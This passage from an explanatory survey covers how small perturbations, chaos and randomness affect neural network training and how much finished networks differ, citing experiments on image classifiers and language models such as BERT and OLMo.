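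Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, found hints of both regular and chaotic behaviour in another shallow network, depending on the learning rate. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) made the clearest measurement of exponential growth so far in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons and about 50,000 weights on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They used every image at every step and kept the learning rate constant, which left no randomness in the training. For each of 50 starting points, they made five copies of the network and changed every weight in each copy by at most 10⁻⁸.

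With a learning rate of η = 10, the distance between the copies grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average exponent was about 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled at every step and grew by a factor of roughly 700 million over the 30 steps. At low learning rates, the distance did not grow exponentially. Exponential growth began somewhere between η = 1 and η = 10, and at η ≈ 7.5 it appeared from virtually every starting point. The network also reached 90% accuracy in the fewest steps at about that rate. At much higher rates it failed to learn.

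The researchers found the same pattern with other activation functions, in a network with two hidden layers, in a convolutional network and on two other datasets. But they describe these learning rates as unconventionally large. The starting weights were also unusually large, with a standard deviation of 1. Common rules would make them 20 to 30 times smaller in the first layer of such a network. Training can therefore amplify tiny differences extremely fast, but an exponent of 0.68 is probably not typical of ordinary training.

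*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, reduced all the weights at each step to a single number and still recovered both the exponent and the time at which the growth levelled off.

Herrmann and colleagues point to negative curvature as the source of the growth, and Jiménez-González and colleagues point to large learning rates. These explanations can overlap, because a higher learning rate also speeds up growth where the curvature is negative. With a curvature of −1, a small difference grows by a factor of 1.1 per step when the learning rate η is 0.1, and by a factor of 2 when η is 1.

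### Is "chaos" the right word?

Herrmann and colleagues use "chaotic" to mean only sensitive to small changes in the starting weights. The strict definition also requires that trajectories can get from any region to any other, that there are repeating trajectories arbitrarily close to every point, and that the system stays within a bounded region. A number that keeps doubling has a positive Lyapunov exponent of 0.69, but it isn't chaotic because it grows without bound, and its path is easy to predict. In a chaotic system, trajectories keep separating but also keep folding back into the same limited space.

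Gradient descent can meet the strict definition of chaos. Take a single weight w with the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has two valleys, at −1 and 1. Farid calculated how the weight behaves at different learning rates η for a loss of this shape. Up to η = 1, the weight can settle at the bottom of a valley. Just above 1, it alternates forever between two values. It cycles through four values from about 1.24 and eight from near 1.29, and from about 1.31 Farid found no repeating pattern of up to 64 steps. Jiménez-González and colleagues calculated positive Lyapunov exponents for the same loss at high learning rates.

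There are also mathematical proofs for simple models. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) covers matrix factorization, which includes the tiny w₁w₂ network above as its simplest case. Near the largest learning rate at which training still converges, an arbitrarily small change in the starting weights can lead to a very different result. The topological entropy is at least log 3, which means roughly that the number of distinguishable trajectories at least triples with every step.

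In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) found lasting chaos in a network with four weights, trained on eight data points at η = 2.7. When its two hidden neurons started identical, they stayed identical, but their weights kept changing within a bounded region without settling. The largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.119, so small differences grew by about 13% per step.

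Ordinary training differs from these examples in several ways. Engineers usually change the learning rate during training and lower it towards zero at the end. The factor 1 − ηh then approaches 1 whatever the curvature, so small differences barely change. Training also ends after a limited number of steps, while the strict definition of chaos concerns long-run behaviour. Differences stop growing exponentially once they are large, as in the MNIST experiment. Exponential growth may not occur at all in some networks, since Kwok and colleagues did not see it in the weight distances between their image classifiers.

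The best argument for calling training chaotic is that a short chaotic phase has much the same practical effect as lasting chaos. If differences double at every step for 30 steps, halving the initial error lets you predict the weights for only one more step. Physicists call such a phase transient chaos, and that term suits the MNIST results well. For training in general, "sensitive to small changes" is a safer description, because the evidence for sensitivity is much stronger than for strict chaos.

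### Unpredictable paths and unpredictable outcomes

A chaotic system can still have predictable long-run averages, because it may stay in the same region whatever its exact path. Ly and Gong argue that neural networks have a more serious problem, which they call riddled basins. A basin is the set of starting weights that lead to a particular outcome. In a riddled basin, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome, so measuring the starting weights more precisely hardly helps predict the result. In their four-weight network, they had to reduce the uncertainty in the starting weights by a factor of almost 10,000 to halve the chance of a different outcome.

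They then tested a 12-layer image classifier on handwritten digits, half with corrupted labels. They varied the size of the change to the starting weights over ten orders of magnitude, and pairs of networks disagreed on about 2.9% of the images however small the change was. Networks trained without corrupted labels behaved similarly. Lower learning rates made the outcomes reproducible, but the networks performed worse.

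These results fit riddled basins, but ordinary exponential growth would also explain them. If changes grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, one that starts ten orders of magnitude smaller needs only 242 more steps to reach the same size. If training is much longer than that, the result will look the same for every size of change that a computer can store. Ly and Gong call riddling a candidate explanation, and suggest that two networks could behave alike at the edge of stability but differ in how reproducible they are, depending on the symmetries of their weights. Testing that would help distinguish the two explanations.

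### Central flows: a smooth path under the oscillations

Cohen and colleagues agree that the details of training at the edge of stability are often chaotic, especially when several directions swing at once and affect each other. But they show that the average path is much easier to predict. When one averages the gradient over the swings, the term that sends the weights back and forth cancels, and the term that lowers the sharpness remains. This leaves a smooth path, which they call the central flow:

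dw/dt = −η [ ∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w) ]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Nobody has to follow the individual swings to find it. Since the sharpness stays at about 2/η, the swings must lower it exactly as fast as the ordinary gradient would raise it, and only one value of σ² does that:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets mean the same as in the formula for CKA. This version is for one swinging direction, and the researchers also derived a version for any number of directions. When the sharpness is below the limit, there are no swings to average, and the central flow follows the gradient downhill.

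When six kinds of network, including a transformer, were trained on small datasets, their weights generally stayed close to the path predicted by the central flow, and their outputs mostly matched too. The actual loss jumped up and down, while the loss along the central flow never rises.

Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives it more systematically, though still without a rigorous proof. He splits the loss into a main part and a much smaller one, and shows that gradient descent approaches the central flow as the smaller part shrinks. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the swings. The added equation reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η before settling, which the central flow leaves out.

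Two runs can therefore have completely different swings and still follow nearly the same path. The results also suggest that small differences don't always grow until the networks are far apart. The central flow is only an approximation, and its errors are far larger than a one-bit change, yet the real weights mostly stayed close to the predicted ones. They should soon have moved far away if training had amplified every error as strongly as it did in Summers and Dinneen's networks.

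However, averaging out the swings does not remove the ridges. In the w₁w₂ network, the two runs that start on opposite sides of zero have no swings, and they still follow smooth paths to different weights. The central flow can predict where each run goes from its starting point, but the two predicted paths remain separate.

The approximation is also less accurate with high learning rates, with cross-entropy (the loss function that most classifiers use), and with ReLU (an activation function that replaces negative values with zero), all of which are common in practice. Most importantly, the theory covers only training without momentum that uses all the data at every step. Most real training uses small random batches, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether it follows any single smooth path through the weights. They suggest that an equation might still predict the loss or the network's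 outputs even if none can predict the weights.

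## When during training is a network most sensitive?

The basin an image classifier ends in is most sensitive to changes at the very start of training. Changing a single weight before the first step can lead to a different basin, while the same change a few hundred steps later has much less effect. The classifier's predictions on individual images stay sensitive for far longer. In the one language model that researchers have tested closely, sensitivity seems to have risen and fallen with the learning rate.

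### Splitting one run into two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced the standard test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own data order and augmentation. Then they blended the two sets of final weights in 30 proportions and measured each blend's error rate on test photographs. They called the network stable from step k if the worst blend's error rate was less than 2 percentage points above the average error rate of the two copies.

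When the copies split before the first step, the barrier was usually as high as it could be, and the worst blends did no better than guessing. The one exception was a small network for handwritten digits (266,000 weights, 24,000 steps), whose error rose by less than a point. The larger networks all became stable well before the end of training:

| Network and data | Weights | Length of training | Stable from | Test error at that point | Final test error |
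|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 274,000 | 63,000 steps | step 2,000 (3%) | 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 million | 63,000 steps | step 1,000 (1.5%) | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | about 25 million | 90 epochs | epoch 18 (20%) | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | about 25 million | about 170 epochs | epoch 28 (16%) | 33% | 22% |

These figures are based on errors on test photographs. On the training photographs, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split point the researchers tried.

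The networks still had a lot to learn when they became stable. At step 2,000, ResNet-20 was closer to its starting weights than to its final ones. Its two copies then ended up more than half as far apart as the distance the network covers in a whole training run. Yet every blend of their weights was about as accurate as the copies.

Frankle and colleagues tested whether late copies stay connected only because they have less time to separate. They trained copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full number of steps after the split, no matter when they split, and the barriers were the same as before.

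Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the test and also tracked the network's tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one input would change the output for another. In a ResNet-20 trained for 200 epochs, the barrier fell to about zero if the copies split after the first two or three epochs. The kernel changed quickly while the barrier was falling and slowly afterwards.

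This suggests why networks become stable. If the tangent kernel stopped changing, training would work as it does in a linear model, where small differences don't grow. But the kernel never quite stopped changing, so the explanation is incomplete. When Fort and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation partway through training, the approximation matched the full network's accuracy only if they switched after 30 to 90 epochs, long after the barrier had disappeared.

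### A single push

In these experiments the copies received different data at every step after the split. That makes it hard to tell how much of the separation comes from the network's own sensitivity and how much from the constant supply of new differences. Kwok and colleagues isolated the sensitivity with a procedure in five steps:

1. Choose the starting weights, either random ones or those of a network that has already had some training.
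2. Train the network for t steps.
3. Copy it, and change the copy's weights slightly.
4. Train both networks to the end with the same data order, the same augmentation and deterministic hardware.
5. Measure how different the finished networks are.

Without the change in step 3, the two networks were identical. The size of each change, or push, is given as a percentage of the typical length of the weight vector at the start of training. Some pushes went in a random direction, and others followed the gradient of one extra batch of data, which is like giving one copy an additional training step.

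Their main network was a ResNet-20 with about a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. A push of 0.01% before the first step led to a large barrier. So did an equally small change to a single weight, which is a smaller disturbance than hardware nondeterminism causes. The same pushes made after 125 steps, or 0.5% of training, led to much smaller barriers. From halfway through training, only pushes of about 10% had any effect on the barrier.

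Sensitivity therefore fell sharply well before Frankle's networks became stable. One push is a weaker disturbance than different data at every step, which may partly explain the gap. Kwok and colleagues ran both tests on the same kind of network, with the push as large as the random variation in a single training step. The barriers from the push were a lower bound on the barriers from continuing noise.

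At the start of training, random pushes and pushes along a batch gradient both led to high barriers, and the direction made little difference. Later, the network was more sensitive to pushes along a batch gradient. Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers, so the pushes had apparently done more than shuffle equivalent neurons.

### Warm-up, width, batch size and Adam

Engineers usually begin training with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. In the experiments above, the warm-up lasted 500 steps. Extending it to 5,000 of the 25,000 steps made the network less sensitive. An 8-layer network that was wider but had a similar number of weights was less sensitive still, and combining it with the long warm-up reduced sensitivity further. But a push before the first step still led to a barrier.

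Summers and Dinneen also found that wider networks differed less between runs. Pairs of runs of their 14-layer classifier, trained for 500 epochs, disagreed on 10.7% of the test photographs at the standard width and on 3.8% at eight times that width. But wider networks are also more accurate, which by itself leaves less room for disagreement. At both widths, a one-bit change caused nearly as much disagreement as all sources of randomness together.

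Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, made the ResNet-20 more sensitive over a run of 20,000 steps. Summers and Dinneen found that Adam made no difference to the variation between finished networks, but the two results may be compatible. If a one-bit change already has almost the full effect, greater sensitivity can add little to that variation.

The evidence on batch size is contradictory. Kwok and colleagues write in their main text that raising the batch size from 128 to 512 made training less sensitive, but in an appendix they report higher barriers with larger batches. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which large batches and low learning rates counteracted the effect of data order. Those experiments used continuing noise, which larger batches reduce directly because an average over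 more examples varies less. So large batches could keep two runs together even if they did not reduce sensitivity to a single push.

### More pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

Barriers matter in practice because engineers sometimes merge fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. If the barrier between two models is high, their average will perform badly.

For small image classifiers, pretraining (the long first stage of training, before fine-tuning) made the later stage much more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 75,000 steps on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps. A push of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning left the two networks' weights 39.4 apart, and a push a thousand times larger left them only slightly farther apart, at 40.4. Neither push produced a measurable barrier, so the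 two networks stayed in the same basin in both cases. When fine-tuning began from a copy saved after only about 180 steps of pretraining, the barriers were more like those in training from scratch.

In language models, more pretraining sometimes had the opposite effect. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model with about 110 million weights, from copies saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The copy with the most pretraining had the highest barriers on two tasks: judging whether a sentence answers a question (about 2,500 steps of fine-tuning) and judging whether one statement follows from another (500 steps). They saw the same trend in OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems for 5,000 steps.

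The effect also appeared in vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. Two of them had 86 million weights each, but one had received an extra round of training on ImageNet. After five epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the one with extra training had barriers about ten times as high as the other's. Kwok and colleagues suspect that a heavily pretrained network fits its original data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they didn't test this.

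### Why late randomness still changes the accuracy

Summers and Dinneen got a result that seems to conflict with all this. They tested whether early sensitivity explained why every source of randomness had such similar effects in their experiments. They trained their 14-layer classifier identically up to a chosen epoch and only then let the data order, the augmentation or the hardware vary. They trained 100 networks for each starting point.

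Accuracy varied nearly as much when randomness was introduced after 50 of the 500 epochs, or about 4,900 of 49,000 steps, as when it was present from the start. The variation shrank only gradually when the randomness began later, which suggests that the beginning of training is not the only part that matters. By epoch 50 these networks had probably been stable for a long time in Frankle's sense, although Summers and Dinneen did not measure barriers.

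Much of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. The spread in accuracy depends on how many photographs the networks classify differently, and two networks with no barrier between them can differ on many. Frankle and colleagues measured both the barrier and the number of differing answers on the same pairs of CIFAR-10 networks. When they split the copies later in training, the barrier vanished, but the networks still differed on about as many photographs. Fort and colleagues found that copies split later gave somewhat more similar answers, though clear differences remained.

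How often two networks disagree roughly predicts how much accuracy varies between runs. Two of Summers and Dinneen's networks give different answers on about 1,070 of the 10,000 test photographs. If chance decides which network is right each time, their scores will typically differ by about √1,070 ≈ 33 photographs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points for each network. The true figure should be slightly lower, because sometimes both are wrong. The measured values were between 0.21 and 0.26 points. As long as randomness late in training changes about as many answers, accuracy will vary about as much, whether or not the networks share a basin.

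Splitting later sometimes reduces both the barrier and the disagreement between copies. When Frankle and colleagues removed most of a ResNet-20's weights and trained the rest, copies that split late had no barrier between them and disagreed on about 350 test photographs, compared with about 1,100 for copies that split at the start.

The experiments also disturbed training in different ways. A tiny one-time change has to grow before it matters, while continuing noise adds new differences at every step and can keep two networks apart even if those differences don't grow, as it does in linear models.

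Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, compared the two kinds of disturbance in the same language model. They took a version of OLMo with 1.485 billion weights that had already been through pretraining and trained it for 2,000 more steps, using a newer optimizer called Muon for most of the weights. At three points they made two copies. In some tests they gave one copy a tiny push, and in others they gave the copies different data. After 200 more steps, they counted how often the copies disagreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word):

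| Copies made at step | Disagreement after one push | Disagreement with different data |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.1–1.4% | 13.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.5–1.6% | 8.7% |
| 2,000 | 1.1–1.4% | 3.0% |

Different data had a much larger effect than a push, and that effect declined gradually, much as in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. The falling learning rate probably contributed to the decline, since the copies have less chance to move apart when the steps are smaller.

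### How differences pass through Adam's memory

The main experiments in *Hidden Sensitivity* concern a smaller language model, with 76.8 million weights, trained from scratch on web text for 5,000 steps. Its optimizer was AdamW, a common variant of Adam. For every weight, Adam remembers two running averages, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (r). Leaving out some small corrections, each step is

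mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)gₜ
rₜ₊₁ = β₂rₜ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η mₜ₊₁ / √rₜ₊₁

Here β₁ and β₂ determine how long the memory lasts. Dividing by √r increases the step size for weights with small gradients.

Suppose a second run's weights differ by a tiny amount δ. Its gradient differs by about Hδ, as in plain gradient descent. With Adam, this also adds (1 − β₁)Hδ to the difference in the average m and about 2(1 − β₂)gHδ to the difference in the average r. Both affect the next update, and therefore the weights and the next gradient.

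The memory also preserves old differences. With this model's settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, half of a difference in m remains after about 7 steps, and half of a difference in r after about 700. Dividing by √r can also enlarge differences. If a weight's gradients have typically been around 0.001, a difference of 0.00001 in m becomes a difference of 0.01 in the update, before it is multiplied by the learning rate.

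Liu and colleagues tested this at ten checkpoints saved 500 steps apart. At each one they changed only the weights, only m or only r by one part in 100,000, then trained the changed and unchanged copies on the same data for 200 steps. They measured the difference between the two copies' updates relative to the length of an update. On average it was 0.505 after a change to the weights, 0.507 for m and 0.529 for r. A small error in Adam's memory (m or r) therefore had about as much effect as one in the weights.

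### Steps 2,000 and 4,000

These averages conceal large differences between checkpoints. A change of one part in 100,000 to the weights had a large effect at step 2,000 of 5,000 and almost none at step 4,000:

| Comparison of the two copies (76.8 million weights) | Changed at step 2,000 | Changed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative difference between updates, 200 steps later | 0.960 | 0.039 |
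| Different next-token predictions, 1,000 steps later | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Identical generated texts, 1,000 steps later | 0% | 75% |
| Identical benchmark answers, 1,000 steps later | 87% | 99% |

The average loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), so the difference barely showed in the loss curve. On 200 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the change at step 4,000 flipped no answers, while the change at step 2,000 flipped 28 but left accuracy at exactly 56.0%. Each question has two possible answers, so 14 of the 28 must have gone from right to wrong and the other 14 from wrong to right.

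Slight shifts in the model's probabilities can cause flips like these 28. Guessing would give 50% on PIQA, so a model that scores 56% is close to undecided on many questions. Near-ties also explain how so many next-token predictions can change while the loss stays the same. Generated texts differ even more often, because one different token changes the context for everything after it.

Sensitivity can vary while the loss falls smoothly because the loss measures only how well one run is doing. How fast two runs diverge depends on the curvature, the learning rate and Adam's memory of past gradients. Liu and colleagues combined these into a sensitivity score that estimates how strongly a checkpoint responds to a small random change in its weights. The score was 1.116 at step 2,000 and 0.163 at step 4,000, while the loss fell steadily from 5.48 to 3.92 over the run.

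However, the learning rate accounts for much of the contrast. Under the model's schedule, it was almost four times as high at step 2,000 as at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the final difference between updates had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate and 0.64 with the sensitivity score. Among checkpoints from different seeds with the same step number and nearly the same learning rate and loss, those with higher scores separated barely more than the others. The evidence that sensitivity varies during training independently of the learning rate is therefore weak. The main finding, that a tiny change can alter many predictions without affecting the loss, doesn't depend on the score.

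The contrast between early and late checkpoints recurred with two other seeds. In those runs, the most sensitive checkpoints by the score were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, and the least sensitive was at step 5,000, where the learning rate was lowest.

The study's first checkpoint was at step 500, so it also misses the period when image classifiers are most sensitive. Nobody seems to have perturbed a large language model at its very first steps and followed it to the end of pretraining. Van der Wal and colleagues found that small language models go through consistent stages of learning whatever their seed, one between about steps 1,000 and 10,000 and another between 10,000 and 100,000. Perturbing a model in each stage while holding the learning rate constant would show whether sensitivity depends on what the model is learning at the time.

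### A milder effect in a larger model

The effect was much smaller when Liu and colleagues used AdamW to continue training the 1.485-billion-weight OLMo model for 2,000 steps. Across 28 tests, the copies disagreed on an average of 2.27% of next-token predictions after 200 steps and 2.30% after 1,000. About two thirds of the generated texts remained identical, and between 0.2% and 1.5% of answers changed on each benchmark.

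The larger model had already been pretrained, and its peak learning rate was 40 times lower than the small model's. Either difference alone could explain its lower sensitivity, so the result doesn't show that larger models are less sensitive.

In the version trained with Muon, a change of one part in a million grew roughly 30- to 40-fold per step over the next three steps, by a measure that combines the weights, the updates and the optimizer's memory. Yet after 200 steps the copies' updates differed by only 6% to 9%. Rapid growth over a few steps therefore does not reliably predict how far apart two runs will end up.

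### Making training less sensitive, and the cost

Liu and colleagues also tried to stabilize the 76.8-million-weight model. They trained it normally and calculated the sensitivity score at each checkpoint. Then they trained it again and damped the optimizer during the four 500-step periods with the highest scores, which began at steps 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,500. The damping lowered the learning rate, gave past gradients less weight in Adam's running average of the gradient, made its running average of the squared gradient change more slowly, and capped the size of each update.

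This greatly reduced the effect of a one-in-100,000 change at step 2,000. After 200 steps, the copies disagreed on 0.83% of next-token predictions instead of 35.7%, and on 0.07% of benchmark answers instead of 16.2%. The share of identical generated texts rose from 0.8% to 88.3%.

Damping made the model less capable. Its final loss was 4.030 instead of 3.919, which means it gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. Stronger damping reduced the differences between updates further but raised the loss to 4.143. Each damped step also took 21% longer, and choosing the periods required a complete normal run first.

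Choosing the periods by the sensitivity score had only a modest advantage over choosing those with the largest gradients. When the researchers damped the largest-gradient periods for the same total time, the copies disagreed on 0.76% of next-token predictions, slightly less than with the score, and the final loss was practically the same at 4.028. With the score, however, 7.8 percentage points more of the generated texts were identical. Most of the benefit seems to come from damping the optimizer at all.

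It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The researchers followed the stabilized copies for only 200 steps, all within a damped period. The remaining differences could grow once the damping stops, and the results don't show whether two stabilized runs would still agree at step 5,000.

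## How alike are the finished networks on familiar data?

Networks trained with the same recipe usually have almost the same accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Their answers to individual examples are less alike, and two image classifiers typically disagree about as often as each is wrong. The best evidence comes from small image classifiers, because researchers can train them thousands of times. Language models mostly follow the same pattern, but some recipes succeed with one seed and fail outright with another.

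### Lucky seeds

In his main experiment, Jordan trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs. He made 60,000 runs at each length, changing only the seed, and tested every network on the same 10,000 photographs:

| Length of training | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 6.6 |
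| 16 epochs | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 | 1.4 |

The networks in the first row are untrained, and their accuracy varies around 10%, the level of guessing. Longer training narrowed the spread, but even after 64 epochs some seeds looked clearly better than others. The average network classified 94.42% of the photographs correctly, while the luckiest ones got above 95%, making at least 10% fewer errors than the average.

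This luck did not carry over to fresh photographs. Runs that did well on one half of the test set were hardly better than average on the other, and even the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. So with this recipe, a developer who trains many networks and keeps the one with the highest test score gains practically nothing. After short training, however, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

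### Nearly independent errors

If no network is really better than another, each network's errors should be independent. The chance that a network gets a photograph wrong should then depend only on how difficult that photograph is in general, even if we know the network got another one wrong.

Jordan checked whether networks' errors on different test photographs are independent by comparing every pair of photographs. For example, 36.2% of the fully trained networks classified one photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the nearly 50 million pairs, only five differed from the prediction by more than 2 percentage points.

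We can therefore think of a test as 10,000 tosses of biased coins, one for each photograph. If a share εᵢ of runs gets photograph i wrong, the variance of a network's accuracy on n photographs should be

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-epoch networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The textbook formula for a test score treats all photographs as equally difficult and overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5. Nearly every network gets the easy photographs right, so those add almost nothing to the variation.

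### Separating luck from quality

The small gap between 0.145 and 0.149 contains the real differences between networks. A network that really is better will get more photographs right throughout the test set. This makes errors on different photographs go together and pushes the total variance above the coin-toss prediction. Jordan's estimate of the real differences is the excess, with a small correction:

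σ² = n/(n − 1) × [ variance of test-set accuracy − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the networks' true accuracy, the accuracy they would have on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. He proved that the estimate of σ² is correct on average for any test set.

After 4 epochs, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points, while coin tosses alone would produce 0.22. Removing their contribution leaves √(0.56² − 0.22²) ≈ 0.52 points, so most of the variation comes from real differences between the networks. After 64 epochs, real differences have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points and make up about a twentieth of the variance. On 10,000 new photographs, two such networks would typically differ by about five expected errors.

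The learning rate affects these real differences more than it affects the spread in test scores. In Jordan's experiments, a learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the smallest spread. Doubling it raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but raised the estimated variance of true accuracy fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that does not cause real differences between runs.

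Data augmentation also reduced the spread in accuracy between runs. Removing it lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, and so did removing 80% of the training photographs. But accuracy had 3.5 times as much variance without augmentation as with the smaller training set.

### Calibration and the error/(2n) formula

Jordan attributes the remaining variation in test scores to calibration across runs. A training recipe is calibrated if 70% of the photographs that 70% of runs call "cat" show cats, and if the same holds for every other category and percentage. This is a property of many runs taken together, so a single network can still be overconfident.

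Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". Calibration then means that among inputs to which a share q of runs answers "yes", the correct answer is "yes" for a share q. A randomly chosen run wrongly answers "yes" with probability q(1 − q) and wrongly answers "no" with the same probability, so the error rate on these inputs is 2q(1 − q).

Now take one of these inputs and compare the runs. A share q of them gives one answer and a share 1 − q the other, so the variance in whether a run gets this input right is q(1 − q). That is exactly half the error rate, and the same is true when we average over all inputs. If errors are nearly independent, dividing by the number of test inputs n gives the variance of the test score:

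variance of test-set accuracy ≈ error / (2n)

For a recipe with 5% error and a test set of 10,000 inputs, the variance is 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025. The standard deviation is the square root, about 0.0016 or 0.16 percentage points. With only 1,000 test inputs, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points. Real differences between networks would add to this variation.

To test the formula, Jordan divided the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups in all 511 possible ways and treated each division as a yes-or-no task. The formula predicted the spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For tasks with k categories, he proved only a lower limit on the variance, error/(nk). For the ten-category task, this limit is a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half the measured value.

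The formula also means that a calibrated recipe can't give identical answers in every run unless it makes no errors. If all runs gave the same answer to every input, q would always be 0 or 1, and calibration would require every answer to be correct.

### Two runs disagree about as often as each errs

The same reasoning predicts how often two runs disagree. If a share q of runs answers "yes", two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is also the error rate. In a calibrated recipe, disagreement therefore equals error on average, including when there are more than two categories.

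Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reported this pattern in *Distributional Generalization* before researchers had this explanation for it. They trained pairs of classifiers on separate sets of examples. Classifiers with a given accuracy could agree at a wide range of rates, but the rate of agreement was close to the accuracy of each classifier. This was true of neural networks and of simpler methods such as decision trees.

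They suggest that a network that fits its training data perfectly also reproduces the pattern of its training labels, including the mistakes, on new data. In one experiment, they labelled 30% of the cats in the training data as objects, then trained a network to tell animals from objects. The network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its answers for other animals were largely unaffected. Two networks that reproduce random mistakes in this way will often make them on different cats.

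In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that even when two networks learned from the same examples and differed only in their seeds, they disagreed nearly as often as each was wrong. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The two rates stayed within about 30% of each other even when networks trained on just 2,000 photographs got more than half of their answers wrong. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers had similarly close rates, with about 10% error and 10.7% disagreement.

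Developers can use this result to estimate a network's error rate without knowing any correct answers. They train the network twice and count how often the two copies disagree on new inputs. When the disagreement rate equals the error rate on a task with two possible answers, each copy also shares half of its mistakes with the other.

Jiang and colleagues proved that calibration leads to this equality, but did not explain why networks should be calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the argument is circular in practice, because checking whether a recipe is calibrated on new data requires the correct answers, and with those one could measure the error directly. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as they included photographs on which the networks disagreed more. It was worse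 still on CINIC-10, which adds photographs from ImageNet. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so this relationship may be more robust than the calibration argument used to explain it.

Wrong labels can break the equality between error and disagreement. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, used an artificial task in which a random 15% of the labels were wrong, so no method could get below 15% error. He trained random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, on separate samples of the data. Their error was 15.4%, but two forests disagreed on only 1.4% of inputs. Each forest nearly always found the best possible answer, which counted as an error whenever the label was wrong. A method that copies the label of the most similar training example had 27% error and 30% disagreement. Low disagreement can therefore mean that both models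 make the same unavoidable errors.

### Two cases where runs differ in quality

Jordan found two exceptions to his main result. One was fine-tuning BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same. He fine-tuned the standard version, BERT-base, and the larger BERT-large 1,000 times each, with 3,668 training examples:

| Recipe | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
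|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| Image classifier, ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The test scores of BERT-base vary more than those of the image classifiers, but mostly because its test set has only 1,725 examples. The 15% of seeds that scored best on one set of examples were only 0.09 points better than average on another. In contrast, nearly all of BERT-large's variation is real, and its test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between seeds, so it makes sense to train it several times and keep the best model. Size alone may not be the cause of this variation. The recipe had no warm-up, and earlier work that Jordan cites suggests that a warm-up and longer training at a lower learning rate would make BERT-large more stable.

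The other exception was distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several kinds of images. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.071 on a newer collection meant to match them, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same categories. With a standard deviation of 0.257, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average, even though all 50 are about equally accurate on photographs.

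### Average scores of language models

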